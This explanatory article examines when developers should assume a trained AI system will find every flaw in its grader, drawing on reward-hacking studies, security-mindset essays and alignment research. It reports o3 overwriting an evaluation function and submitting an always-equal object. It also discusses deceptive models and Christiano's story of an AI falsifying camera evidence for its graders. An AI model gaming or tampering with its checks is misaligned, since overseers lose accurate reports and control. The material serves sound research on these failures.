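# When to assume that a trained AI system will find every flaw in its grader

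## Graders, trained policies and flaws

A grader is whatever scores an AI system's outputs during training. It can be a person, a second AI model acting as a judge, a suite of tests run on submitted code, or a reward model, which is trained on human ratings to predict how people would rate new outputs. Developers use the scores to decide which behaviour to strengthen, so both the grader's correct scores and its mistakes affect the trained system.

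AI safety researchers disagree about how to plan for a grader's mistakes. Some assume that a trained system will find every one, however obscure. Critics answer that training does not search for every mistake, and that the assumption overstates the danger from weak systems and from systems that act mostly on habit. The disagreement matters because a grader that has to withstand every possible exploit costs far more to build than one that only has to be right about ordinary outputs.

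### Selecting and training by grade

A policy is a trained system described as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output in each situation. A language model may answer the same request in two different ways, and its policy determines how likely each answer is. The base policy is the policy before anyone optimizes it against the grader in question.

The simplest way to use a grader is best-of-n selection. The developer draws n outputs from the policy, scores each with the grader and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the method as a random search for a high-scoring output among those the policy can produce, and warns that a larger n can make it easier to find outputs that exploit the grader's errors.

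Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The training algorithm samples some outputs, collects their scores, adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely, and then samples again from the altered policy. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, ran a small version of this loop on mathematics problems, with eight answers to each of 32 problems per step for 300 steps, or 76,800 graded answers in a run. Their algorithm adjusted each grade by subtracting the average of its group of eight and dividing by the group's spread. If one answer in eight passes, its adjusted grade is about +2.5, and the seven failures get about −0.35 each. If seven pass, each pass gets only about +0.35. If all eight receive the same grade, the model learns nothing from that group. An answer that the policy never samples receives no grade, so training cannot directly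 reinforce it.

Optimization pressure is how strongly a selection or training process favours highly graded outputs. In best-of-n selection, n measures it. In reinforcement learning, the usual measure is KL divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average, over the outputs the new policy produces, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each output is than under the base policy, and its unit is the nat. If every output the new policy produces is ten times likelier than before, the divergence is about 2.3 nats. Trainers often subtract from the grade a penalty proportional to the KL divergence because, as Liu and colleagues explain, a policy that drifts too far may exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving.

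### Why every grader is a stand-in

Designers want working programs, true answers or useful advice, and the grader's score is a proxy for these. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how the proxy falls short for the main kinds of grader. A reward model reduces many people's varied judgments to one number, and it rewards features that went along with approval in its data, such as an authoritative tone or certain formatting. An AI judge has its own blind spots and stylistic biases. Automatic checks cover only the result, so a lucky guess gets the same grade as a sound derivation. In each case the grader gives very different behaviours the same score. The survey connects this to Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

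Some grader errors are harmless. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a grader that adds the same bonus to every output scores each one wrongly but still ranks them perfectly, so selecting by its scores does no harm. He also allows that a single score can capture everything that matters for a particular task. "Every grader has flaws" is therefore a strong generalization about graders of open-ended work, but not a theorem. The harmful errors are flaws in a narrower sense, meaning sets of outputs that the grader scores high even though they are bad by the designers' intent.

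A grader can be accurate on ordinary answers and still have crude flaws. Lyu and colleagues audited seven AI judges on 471 mathematics problems, giving them empty or meaningless strings in place of answers. One judge accepted a single opening brace as correct on 63% of the problems and the words "Thought process:" on 61%. Another accepted each string on at most 0.4%. The six judges tested on ordinary answers from the model being trained had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on right and on wrong answers) of 0.93 to 0.99.

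Reward hacking means getting a high grade through a flaw in the grader instead of doing the intended task. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, gave the first formal definition, a stricter one in which optimizing the proxy must lead to poor performance on the true objective. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy score can never lower the expected true value. The looser sense is more convenient here because an exploit can also raise the grade without changing the real quality. Neither sense requires malice. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that neglect alone can explain why the qualities a finite evaluation leaves out stay poor.

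### Misleading the grader and tampering with it

"Grader corruption" covers two ways a system can make a grader's verdict worthless. The system can give the grader inputs that it misjudges, as when a model submits "Thought process:" to a judge that mistakes the phrase for a correct answer. It can also tamper, which means changing the grader or its records. METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do on their own, describes a clear case of tampering in its post *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR gave OpenAI's o3 a programming-contest task. The model replaced the evaluation function with one that always returned success, and submitted a trivial program.

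A developer can block much tampering by keeping the grader's code out of the system's reach, but the grader still has to accept inputs and may misjudge some of them. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) makes a similar distinction between models that overwrite tests or delete assertions and models whose outputs satisfy the check without achieving the task's purpose.

The border between supplying a misleading input and changing the grader is not sharp. In another METR task, o3 returned an object built to come out as "equal" in any comparison. The object was an input to the scoring code, but it also changed what the code did. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines tampering more broadly, to include improper influence on the information that reaches the grader. Under that definition, a robot that holds a picture in front of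 the grader's camera has tampered, while the division above counts the picture as a misleading input.

### A test suite with one flaw

A simple grader can illustrate the dispute. It runs a fixed set of tests on each program and returns a pass or a fail. Every correct program passes, but the grader has a single flaw, which is that one kind of program passes every test without solving the task. For example, if the task is to sort any list of numbers and the tests use five lists, such a program could store the five sorted lists and return the one that matches each test. The base policy produces this kind of program with probability p, the base rate of the flaw.

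In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse graders of this type. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is training on the verdicts of automatic checks. They divide outputs into correct responses, rejected responses and "hacks", which are incorrect responses that the grader accepts. Training raises the total probability of acceptance, regardless of how that total splits between correct responses and hacks. Suppose that out of 10,000 programs from the base policy, 3,000 are correct, one exploits the flaw and the rest fail. After some training, 2,500 are correct and 1,000 exploit the flaw. The pass rate rises from about 30% to 35%, while the share of correct programs falls from 30% to 25%.

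The grades would not reveal the decline. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can detect hacks from the training record alone, even if it includes the model's parameters and every prompt, output and grade, because the record would look the same if all the passes were genuine. Someone has to check correctness by other means, such as reading a sample of the accepted programs. They also cite a real case similar to the sorting example. Models that had to infer a general rule from labelled examples often listed each example's label instead, and the verifier accepted these answers because it checked only the examples it had.

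Lyu and colleagues provide one estimate of how large p is in practice. They sampled 174,760 answers from their base policy, a small language model, and found 19, or about one in 9,200, that fell into any of 14 known patterns for fooling AI judges. The figure comes from one model working on mathematics problems, so it is weak evidence of how often a stronger model would write a cheating program. But it shows that outputs exploiting a flaw can be very rare even when the flaw is obvious to anyone who probes the grader. The study also predicts which pattern training will reinforce first by multiplying how often the policy produces each pattern by how often the judge accepts it. In the test-suite example, the grader accepts the cheating program every time, so the rate of undeserved passes is p.

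### Two ways to treat the flaw

Suppose the probability p that an ordinary output hits a flaw is one in ten thousand. The average-case assumption is that the flaw matters only that often. A developer who assumes this expects one undeserved pass per ten thousand submissions, compares that with the grader's other errors and probably leaves the flaw alone. She can estimate this rate by drawing a large sample from the base policy and checking the passes by hand.

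On the worst-case assumption, the trained policy will exploit any flaw that exists, however rare it is among ordinary outputs. The value of p then drops out of the reasoning. The developer cannot trust a pass on any task where a cheating program is possible, until she has closed the flaw or limited the optimization. A clean sample does not reassure her either, since a flaw may be absent from the sample and present in the grader. (This is the security mindset, the habit of asking how one could make a system fail, applied to graders.)

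Each assumption is clearly right in some setting. When n = 1, best-of-n sampling involves no selection, so undeserved passes occur at the rate p. A search through every possible program would certainly find the flaw, and if the policy could not solve the task honestly, the search would have no other passing program to return. Where honest solutions are easy to find, the cheating program has no such advantage, because it earns the same grade. Real training lies somewhere between a single draw and an exhaustive search.

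Liu and colleagues give the statistical reason why a reward model's average error is not enough to judge it by. Developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy on outputs collected beforehand. Optimization then picks outputs for their high scores, and it can concentrate on the region where the reward model overrates them. A small average error on the collected outputs does not limit the error on the outputs that optimization selects. This is an argument about what can happen, but how far a given process moves towards the overrated region depends on how well it searches.

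### Who does the searching

The training algorithm is one candidate for what finds a flaw in the grader, although it neither represents the flaw nor aims to find it. Wahi observes that an optimizer does not need to represent the flaw, since repeatedly keeping high-scoring outputs can be enough to concentrate probability on outputs that exploit it. But the algorithm depends on which outputs the policy happens to sample. Best-of-n selection also depends on this, but it does not change the policy.

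The trained model may also search for flaws itself. In a single attempt, a capable model can read a task, work out how a grader will probably check the result and write a program to suit that check. If it does this regularly, its cheating programs are no longer accidents, and the rate of cheating measured in a model without this habit is a poor guide to how often it will cheat. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) makes a related distinction between models that learn to exploit faulty rewards during training and models that exploit flaws in their instructions once they are in use. METR's examples are of the second kind. METR notes that o3 received no reward for its scores on these tasks, and takes the cheating as evidence of what earlier training had taught it. It is harder to tell from the behaviour alone whether o3 looked for a flaw each time or repeated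 a type of trick that training had strengthened.

Outside users who want forbidden answers from a deployed model also search for flaws, deliberately probing its safeguards and sharing what works. Planning for the worst from human attackers is ordinary security practice. The dispute is instead about when the training algorithm or the trained model searches well enough to justify the same worst-case assumption.

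## The case for assuming that every flaw will be found

The worst-case assumption comes from computer security. In *The Security Mindset*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2008) contrasted good engineers, who think about how to make things work, with security professionals, who think about how to make them fail. One of his examples is a toy ant farm sold without ants. The buyer wrote an address on a card, and the company posted the ants there. A friend was surprised that ants could come by post, while Schneier noticed that the company would send live ants to anyone whose address he wrote on the card.

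The card's designer had assumed that buyers would give their own address. *Security is Mathematics*, a reply to Schneier, argues that the habit of questioning such hidden assumptions is not unique to security, and that universities have taught it for centuries. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the habit central to his case about AI. He set out that case in 2017 in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue between a security professional and a philanthropist. Most of the dialogue is about passwords and e-mail, but each of its steps has a counterpart for graders.

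### Rare inputs and a search that finds them

Suppose a program takes one kilobyte of input per session. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8000 possible inputs, or about 10^2400. If 10^100 of them make the program misbehave, only one input in 10^2300 is bad. A computer that received a billion random inputs a second for ten billion years would receive about 3 × 10^26 of them, and its chance of receiving even one bad input would be less than 1 in 10^2273. An attacker who understands the program can instead look for a place where the code mishandles input and construct a bad input directly.

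When the philanthropist concludes that security is hard because the enemy may be cleverer than the programmer, the professional replies, "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." If a process selects for outcomes that go along with strange states of the program, those states will turn up far more often than they would by chance. The danger therefore depends on whether the program has bad inputs and whether anything selects for them, not on whether an attacker is clever or means harm.

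A grader's inputs are the outputs that the policy submits. Almost no random kilobyte of text would pass the five-list sorting test, either by sorting or by cheating. But training favours whatever passes, so which outputs it strengthens depends on the grade.

*Goodhart's Curse*, named after a term of Yudkowsky's, gives a statistical version of the claim. Suppose there are ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard error of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, with a standard error of $100. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but someone who picks the action with the highest estimate will pick one of the bad five about 90% of the time, because estimates with larger errors are more likely to be far too high. Adding more options makes this worse. Gradient ascent, which adjusts a policy in small steps towards a higher score,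 doesn't compare a list of options, but its steps will also follow any upward errors in the score.

The essay acknowledges that nobody had yet convincingly explained when the curse applies. Optimizing a flawed score does not always end badly. For example, if the proxy and the true value are positively correlated and jointly normally distributed, picking the highest proxy is still the best way to get a high true value. Later work has supplied some conditions. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, one of a series of posts that became a 2024 conference paper, cites a 2025 theorem by Cassidy Laidlaw that limits the gap between proxy and true reward under certain assumptions.

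The two kinds of engineering also differ in what a designer has to prove. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* (Arbital was an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the AI material) points out that a bridge builder only has to find one design that stands up, while a security designer has to find one that withstands every attack her opponents could make. A hundred failed attacks do not prove that the next one will fail. Similarly, a developer who makes the worst-case assumption has to show that the policy could never learn to produce a bad output that gets a high grade.

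### Blocking attacks and removing assumptions

Yudkowsky divides the security mindset into two skills. The easier one, which he calls ordinary paranoia, is imagining attacks and blocking them. A programmer with this skill worries that someone may read the file of users' passwords, so she hides it in a protected part of the disk. She may also encrypt the file and hide the key elsewhere.

The harder skill is to notice that this defence works only if nobody can get both the file and the key, and to redesign the system so that it no longer depends on that. The standard solution is to store a one-way hash of each password, which is easy to compute from the password but impractical to turn back into it. When someone logs in, the computer hashes what they type and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who reads the whole file still has nothing the system will accept as a password.

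Adding more defences of the first kind helps less than one might expect. If the programmer hides seven keys, an attacker who has found two of them has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and will get the other five the same way. A panel of seven AI judges has a similar weakness. If each judge wrongly accepted one bad output in a hundred, and their errors were independent, all seven would accept the same bad output only once in 10^14. But judges built from similar models may make the same errors, so a phrase that gets a bad output past one judge may get it past the rest.

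The ordinary paranoid would keep the sorting grader's five test lists secret, which works as long as the policy neither learns nor guesses them. The counterpart of the hash is to draw new random lists for every submission and check that each result is in order and contains the same numbers as the input. A program that relies on stored answers will then fail, even if its author has read the grader's code. This still assumes, among other things, that the program cannot alter the checker. It also requires an exact definition of a sorted list. Nobody can define useful advice that exactly, so graders of open-ended work have no obvious equivalent of the hash.

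Yudkowsky suggests that designers write down why they believe a system is safe, using factual statements instead of words such as "secure" or "too hard", though he has some doubt about whether this will help. For example, "nobody can guess the password" might become "every password has at least 50 bits of entropy" and "no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses". If both are true, an attacker has less than one chance in a thousand of guessing a given password.

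For a grader, "training will not find the flaw" might be restated as two claims, that the policy produces a cheating program less than once in ten million outputs and that training grades fewer than 100,000 outputs. If both are true, the chance that training ever rewards a cheat is less than one in a hundred. The first claim is hard to check, since supporting it with 95% confidence would take about 30 million outputs without a single cheat, and it has to stay true while training changes the policy. Still, even by Yudkowsky's own method, a flaw's rarity can be a reason to expect that training will not find it.

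The security mindset also includes a concern with small anomalies. In CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten describes companies that sent e-mail from an address at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own, presumably thinking that replies would go nowhere. Someone registered the domain and received the replies, along with bounced messages that contained bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. A very careful company could have worked out which replies might be dangerous. Felten advises avoiding the failure without first trying to determine whether it is dangerous, because this protects people who are not clever enough to foresee the harm.

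An AI judge in the audit by Lyu and colleagues failed in this way when it accepted a lone opening brace as a correct answer. On Felten's reasoning, a developer should fix this flaw even if her policy almost never submits a lone brace, because it proves that the judge does not check answers in the way she believed, and other inputs may exploit the same failing. MIRI's dialogue gives the example of OpenBSD, a secure operating system whose developers treat any bug that could crash the system as a critical security hole.

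Yudkowsky makes exceptions to this standard. In his sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the professional concedes that ordinary testing removes bugs that many users encounter but leaves those that appear only when something selects for them. She accepts this for a product that handles no money, holds no valuable data and cannot injure anyone.

### Avoiding the search altogether

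Yudkowsky goes from removing assumptions to a stronger rule, that a designer should never run a search that will hurt her if it finds something. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* develops the rule for advanced AI. If a developer disconnects a system's computer to keep it off the internet, and the system is looking for a way online, she is relying on having thought of every route it could think of. Under the principle, she should build a system that would not go online even if it could. She may still disconnect the computer as a precaution, much as a nuclear plant has a containment shell even though nobody intends the core to melt down.

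The principle counts against relying on patches to a grader. Training searches for outputs that the grader scores highly. If some of these are bad, a developer who adds a test for each cheat she discovers is hoping that the search will find no others. She would do better to use a grader that gives no bad output a high score or, if she cannot build one, to search less. *Goodhart's Curse* mentions two ways to search less. One is mild optimization, which does not push for the highest possible score, and the other is to use strategies close to ones people have already approved. It adds that the same search could exploit a loophole in the definition of "mild" or "close".

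AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for a general intelligence, illustrates the danger. It maximizes a numerical reward signal, which Hutter imagined its makers would control in order to train it. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing the reward channel, which is a pure case of tampering. Arbital stresses that AIXI would then be doing exactly what its definition requires, not malfunctioning. But AIXI pursues reward by construction, and the alignment researcher Alex Turner objects that a trained policy need not adopt reward as its goal, so the example is limited evidence about trained systems.

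Arbital calls implementing the principle a major open problem, because the searches designers want tend to contain searches they do not want. A system that looks hard enough for ways to fetch coffee will also look for ways to stop people from shutting it down before it gets the coffee. Similarly, a search for programs that pass a test suite includes programs that pass by cheating.

### Strong learners and false assumptions

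*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* bases its argument on learning. Developers rely on assumptions about what training will teach a system, for example that a model trained only to predict text will not learn to make long-term plans. They are safe if all of these assumptions are true. If one is false, a sufficiently strong learner can discover this, or learn something that follows from it. The developers would then be safer with a weaker learner, but they are trying to build a stronger one. The essay calls this situation adversarial, though it involves no enemy. It uses this argument in place of the familiar picture of a planner that proposes plans to a grader, which it rejects because current models do not work that way. It also acknowledges that many readers are not persuaded by talk of forces that select for strange states.

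In one of its examples, from biology, Michael Wade repeatedly selected insect populations for low numbers of adults. Some populations responded by having fewer young or developing more slowly, but in others the adults ate more of the eggs and larvae. In another example, a superhuman programmer earns reward for working code and loses reward for security holes. If it writes a hole that its graders cannot detect, it still gets the full reward, so training reinforces writing undetectable holes.

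A commenter objected that a false assumption can do harm even if the system never discovers it, as with a badly designed nuclear reactor, and that an intelligent system could discover a false assumption and do nothing about it. The author replied that the assumptions in question are about the learning system itself, which does not answer the second point. A model may have learned that test suites often reuse the same inputs and still write an honest sorting program. Its knowledge leads to cheating only if training has rewarded cheating or if the model has a goal that cheating serves. In the example of the superhuman programmer, training does reward cheating, but only after the model has written its first undetectable hole. The argument is also explicitly about superintelligence, and the author's example is a system that could develop a prototype of general-purpose nanotechnology within a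 year. It gives much less reason to make the worst-case assumption about weaker systems.

### Graders that are learned models

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, made a more empirical case in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Most proposals for aligning an AI system use helper systems, such as reward models and AI judges, to train or check it. FAR.AI's best guess was that a moderately resourced attacker could exploit any machine-learning system of the time that did a non-trivial task. If so, a system trained against a helper may well learn to exploit it.

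Some of the evidence comes from KataGo, a Go program that plays at a superhuman level. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it beat a superhuman version of KataGo in 97% of games. A later opponent still won 76% of games when KataGo searched 10 million positions, although about 2,000 are enough for strongly superhuman play. Reward models also gave high scores to gibberish, which is why trainers had to penalize KL divergence from the original model.

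Whether a system exploits its helper depends on incentive as well as ability, and FAR.AI rates the two separately. It rates the risk as high for reinforcement learning against a reward model, because training directly rewards a high score from the helper. It rates the risk as low to medium for imitation learning, which trains a model to reproduce human demonstrations, because the model gains little by fooling anyone. These ratings are subjective. FAR.AI also gives subjective probabilities for when researchers will make AI systems robust enough that nobody can exploit them to catastrophic effect. It gives a 20% chance that this happens before AI transforms the world, 45% that it happens afterwards and 35% that it never happens.

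The results from Go resemble the training of a language model less than they appear to. Exploiting a weakness was the only realistic way to beat a superhuman opponent, so training had little else to reward. A model that can already solve many of its problems honestly also earns reward for doing so. FAR.AI acknowledges that the "adversary" in training may be a relatively stupid process such as stochastic gradient descent, the standard algorithm for adjusting a model's parameters, but replies that many simple algorithms can fool large networks. Most of those algorithms, however, use the target network's gradients, which show how to change an input to get a different verdict, while ordinary reinforcement learning receives only the grade.

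Later evidence suggests that graders differ widely in how easily they are fooled. The 2026 audit by Lyu and colleagues shows that at least one AI judge still had crude flaws three years after FAR.AI's essay and could be fooled by meaningless strings that another judge almost always rejected. But a judge's resistance to known tricks is weak evidence that it would withstand a search for new ones.

FAR.AI prefers remedies that limit the damage when the helper is fooled. One proposal is to periodically reset the main system to an earlier version and continue training it with the current helper. The helper then only has to avoid being fooled repeatedly by the same trick, which is easier than resisting every trick the first time.

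### What could steer training towards a flaw

Yudkowsky's argument depends on a search that is correlated with the flaw. In the kilobyte example, he assumes that an attacker who understands the system does the searching. Without the attacker, the bad inputs would never turn up. At the end of MIRI's dialogue, he sketches the kind of claim he would like to be able to check for AI, namely that gradient descent on a given objective will reach only systems with certain properties, and that no system with those properties would work out how to kill its programmers. So he too treats what training will reach as a question to settle, and several features of training could lead it to a flaw.

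Grades can guide the policy toward a flaw. A reward model gives each answer a number, so an answer that it slightly overrates scores a little higher than similar answers. Training makes such answers more common, and the next round may include some that the reward model overrates even more. Over many rounds, the policy can move far from anything it would originally have written. A pass-or-fail grader gives no such guidance, because a program that almost succeeds in cheating gets the same grade as any other failure. The policy has to submit a complete cheating program by chance before training can reinforce it. A flaw as rare as the one in the kilobyte example would therefore remain undiscovered, while the chance of finding a more common flaw depends on its base rate and the number of samples.

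When the base policy is a language model, it has already learned from large numbers of human-written programs, some of which return stored answers. It might write such a program once in ten thousand attempts, rather than the once in 10^2300 expected from random bytes. The kilobyte example therefore exaggerates how well rarity protects a grader, at least against cheats that resemble things people have written. What the model has learned is less likely to lead it to a meaningless string that happens to fool one judge.

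A model that deliberately reasons about its grader would be most like the attacker in the example, because it could construct a cheat on its first attempt. Whether training produces systems that seek out flaws on their own is a separate question. A commenter on Arbital's page accepted that designers should expect a maximizer to maximize very well, but found it much more speculative to assume that gradient descent may produce a malicious superintelligence whenever it does something impressive. The reply was that evolution, a hill-climbing process, produced humans, whose goals differ from reproductive fitness. Evolution shows that enough selection can produce such an outcome, but not how much selection it takes.

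Developers can also search for flaws without meaning to. Suppose a laboratory uses a helper to inspect finished systems but never trains on its verdicts. If an expensive system fails, FAR.AI expects the laboratory to adjust the training and try again. If every version is faulty, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing anyway, the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is 64%, even though training never rewarded any of them for fooling the inspection.

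## Assuming the worst as a research method

Yudkowsky expects strong systems to search out every flaw, so he tells designers to plan for that. A researcher can also plan for such a search without expecting it. The inventors of public-key cryptography asked how two people could communicate privately if an eavesdropper read every message between them. Most messages have no eavesdropper, but a method that works against one who reads everything also works when there is none.

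Buck Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, gives this as one of six reasons for assuming the worst. Shlegeris, who works at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thinks researchers often confuse these reasons. Mary Phuong, who commented on his draft, suggested dividing them by two questions: when to believe that things will go badly, and when to work on the situations in which they do, even if those situations are unlikely. Someone who calls a grader's flaw far-fetched has answered the first question but may not have addressed the second.

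### Reasons to expect the worst

A designer should expect the worst when something is optimizing against her. Shlegeris imagines a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend, and ten smart people who check its proposed actions for hidden traps. The AI will probably find a harmful action they miss, even if only a tiny share of possible actions is harmful. He thinks Yudkowsky is basically right in this situation. One commenter argued that this is not really worst-case thinking, because an intelligent opponent makes rare events more likely and a realistic estimate has to allow for that.

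A critic who finds the harmful action far-fetched can argue that nothing selects for such actions, that none exist, or that they are too hard for the adversary to find. Although almost no programs cheat the sorting grader with five fixed test lists, she would still need evidence that training does not favour programs with stored answers, or that it will grade too few programs to come across one.

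*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* applies this reason to human graders. People systematically overlook certain problems, and training on their ratings favours outputs with those problems, even if the model is not very capable. Training does push in this direction, but it can only reinforce answers that the model produces. The argument is therefore more convincing for common faults, such as unjustified confidence, than for rare ones.

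An outcome may also be bad because most of the possible outcomes are bad. Shlegeris's example comes from Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who argued that training has more ways to reach a deceptive model, which behaves well only to get through training, than a robustly aligned one. Their argument doesn't assume that anything is searching for deceptive models. If half of the policies that training might find were aligned, the chance of getting an aligned one would be 50%, so a critic should dispute the claim about what proportion of those policies are aligned.

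The relevant measure for a grader is the share of cheats among the outputs that pass. If 3,000 of 10,000 programs sort correctly and one cheats, almost every pass is honest. On a much harder task, the same policy might write one correct program and ten cheats in 10,000 attempts. Ten of the 11 passes would be cheats, although cheats make up only 0.1% of all programs. A critic who shows that cheating is rare must therefore also show that honest successes are at least as common.

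Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, suggested the planning fallacy as a further reason. People tend to be too optimistic about their plans, so a developer who expects a flaw to do no harm should be less confident. A critic could answer by showing that earlier estimates of the same kind were about right. Even if they were not, the planning fallacy is a reason to correct the estimate, not to assume that failure is certain. If past flaws caused trouble three times as often as developers predicted, it would be reasonable to triple the next estimate.

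### A misaligned model and gradient descent

Shlegeris wrote his post after noticing that he had confused being optimized against with choosing from a space of mostly bad options. A misaligned AI that is trying to get through training will use any method that works. If 100 methods would work and the developers block 90, the AI can still use one of the other ten, so blocking the 90 achieves little.

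A misaligned model that could pass through training undetected does harm only if training produces it, and gradient descent does not search for such models. The risk therefore depends on how common they are among the models that training might produce, not on whether any exist. For example, if ten in every 1,000 of the models that training might produce are misaligned in this way, a measure that removes nine of the ten cuts the chance of getting one from 1% to about 0.1%.

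A commenter pointed out that the number of attempts also matters. This applies to a laboratory that retrains a system after each failed inspection, as FAR.AI expects. If each run independently has a 0.1% chance of producing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does reaches 50% after about 700 runs. The commenter added that a rare outcome can still deserve worst-case treatment if it is terrible enough.

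Shlegeris's distinction only partly carries over to graders. Gradient descent doesn't favour a misaligned model over an aligned one with the same grades, but it does favour high grades, including those earned through a flaw. With a pass-or-fail grader, how much a flaw matters depends on its base rate until training has rewarded the first few cheats. After that, the flaw matters simply because it exists. A policy that deliberately looks for ways to fool its grader is more like Shlegeris's misaligned AI, because blocking nine of its ten tricks may only make it use the tenth.

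### Reasons to work on unlikely failures

Cryptographers assume the worst because a solution to a pessimistic version of a problem usually solves the easier versions too. Shlegeris notes that researchers who design some kinds of adversarial training assume they will have no tools for interpreting a model's internal workings. They want a method that does not depend on such tools, even though they do not believe the assumption is true.

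Similarly, stored answers fail against a sorting grader that draws new random lists for each submission, no matter how often the policy would have tried them. To justify rejecting this grader, a critic would have to show that the pessimistic assumption makes the problem impossible or that the solution takes too many resources, not just that the policy would rarely try stored answers. This is easier to argue for a grader of advice, because useful advice has no exact definition to check against.

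One commenter put the relation between the two standards in a formula. If f(g, x) is how well a grader g performs in situation x, then

min over x of f(g, x) ≤ average over x of f(g, x).

A grader that is good enough in the worst situation is therefore good enough on average, but the reverse does not follow, so the worst-case standard is at least as hard to meet. Another commenter observed that meeting it is often impossible in machine learning, because no method can learn well without some assumptions about its data. This commenter expected most worst-case assumptions to make alignment impossible too, and hoped that assumptions based on experiments would remain true even for very advanced AI.

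One reply was that the force of this objection depends on the goal. Nobody can guarantee good predictions in the worst case, but some algorithms can guarantee predictions not much worse than the best method in a given set would make. Preventing a robot from deliberately murdering its owner might be a similarly modest goal, though the reply left open whether anyone can achieve it. Others mentioned a standard between the worst case and the average. Website engineers often measure the response time that, say, 99% of requests stay within. A developer could likewise require a grader to hold up in 99% of training runs.

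Another reason to study unlikely failures is that effort may do more good there. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe, p, is a logistic function (an S-shaped curve) of the progress made on alignment minus the difficulty of the problem. A little more progress then raises p at a rate proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%, so the same small amount of progress helps about 25 times as much when p is 50%. A researcher who expects things to go well should therefore work on situations that are worse than she expects, and one who expects disaster should work on situations that are better than she expects, as Yudkowsky has argued.

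The factor of 25 assumes that the situations are equally likely, and it disappears if the middling one is 25 times less likely than the others. A commenter added that easier situations may offer more tractable problems, and that a neglected situation can be a better choice than one where everyone already works. A critic would need objections like these. If a developer studies a rare flaw because she thinks her work on it will be unusually useful, she has already granted that the flaw is rare, so the critic has to show that other work would be more useful.

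Many small risks can also add up to a large one. Shlegeris doubts that terrorists will infiltrate the people who label an AI's training data and poison it, but he thinks there are probably 100 scenarios about as plausible. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 39%. He calls the habit of removing such risks one by one "murphyjitsu". A commenter who had worked at a mortgage company described the same problem in ordinary software. The company's program relied on a dozen outside services, each working more than 95% of the time, and was often down. If 12 independent services each worked exactly 95% of the time, all 12 would be working at once only 54% of the time.

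A critic of murphyjitsu has to show that all the flaws taken together are unlikely to matter, which is much harder than showing it for one flaw. The combined rate that Lyu and colleagues measured for 14 known tricks is the right kind of evidence, although it leaves out tricks nobody has thought of. The harm in a far-fetched scenario may also have more ordinary causes. Another commenter noted that a disgruntled employee, a software bug or an intern's mistake could corrupt training data just as a terrorist could, and that all three have corrupted data in important software projects.

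Two reviewers later disagreed about whether Shlegeris's list was useful. One called it banal and said it offered verbal replies to critics without explaining any deep differences between the reasons. The other said it had exposed and cleared up a confusion. The complaint about verbal replies seems too harsh, because the replies call for different evidence. A large sample of ordinary outputs could refute the claim that most passing programs cheat, but it would be irrelevant to someone who wants a grader that works however often programs cheat.

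### Christiano's search for failure stories

Paul Christiano routinely assumes the worst when he designs training methods. When Filan (2021) interviewed him, he was a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and had previously run OpenAI's language model alignment team. *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) describes how he tries to rule out "egregious misalignment", meaning an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. Most techniques for preventing it depend on what neural networks happen to learn. He wants an algorithm that works whatever they learn and performs well enough to compete with unsafe alternatives.

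He proposes an algorithm and looks for any plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment. If he finds one, he adds detail to check whether the story contradicts itself or known facts. If it does, he discards the story. Otherwise he changes the algorithm and starts again. When no algorithm survives, he may add an explicit assumption about the world that rules out the story, or try to combine the failures into an argument that alignment is impossible. He put the chance of finding an algorithm without a known failure story at 25–50%.

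He starts with an AI trained with human graders. The AI predicts what its cameras will show after each possible plan, the graders rate the predicted videos, and the AI chooses a plan that they would rate highly. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than its graders do. It finds a plan that secretly gathers resources and uses them to make the cameras show a convincing fiction, which the graders rate above any real outcome. This is grader corruption, since the graders judge honestly but see false evidence.

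To fix this, he considers giving the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they missed. But the AI being trained may have learned, through a search too large to divide among the assistants, about things outside the cameras' view, such as what code a distant computer is running. If so, the assistants cannot tell whether that computer is falsifying the videos. He next proposes searching only for models of the world that people can understand. But he imagines that such a search might produce a model that describes everything in terms of atoms without connecting them to anything people care about.

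The story about atoms turned out impossible, because a computer cannot run a detailed physical simulation of a situation that includes the computer itself. But the problem returned when he replaced the atoms with a simpler description that people would still find alien. Checking for contradictions can therefore rule out a story, but often only in its original form.

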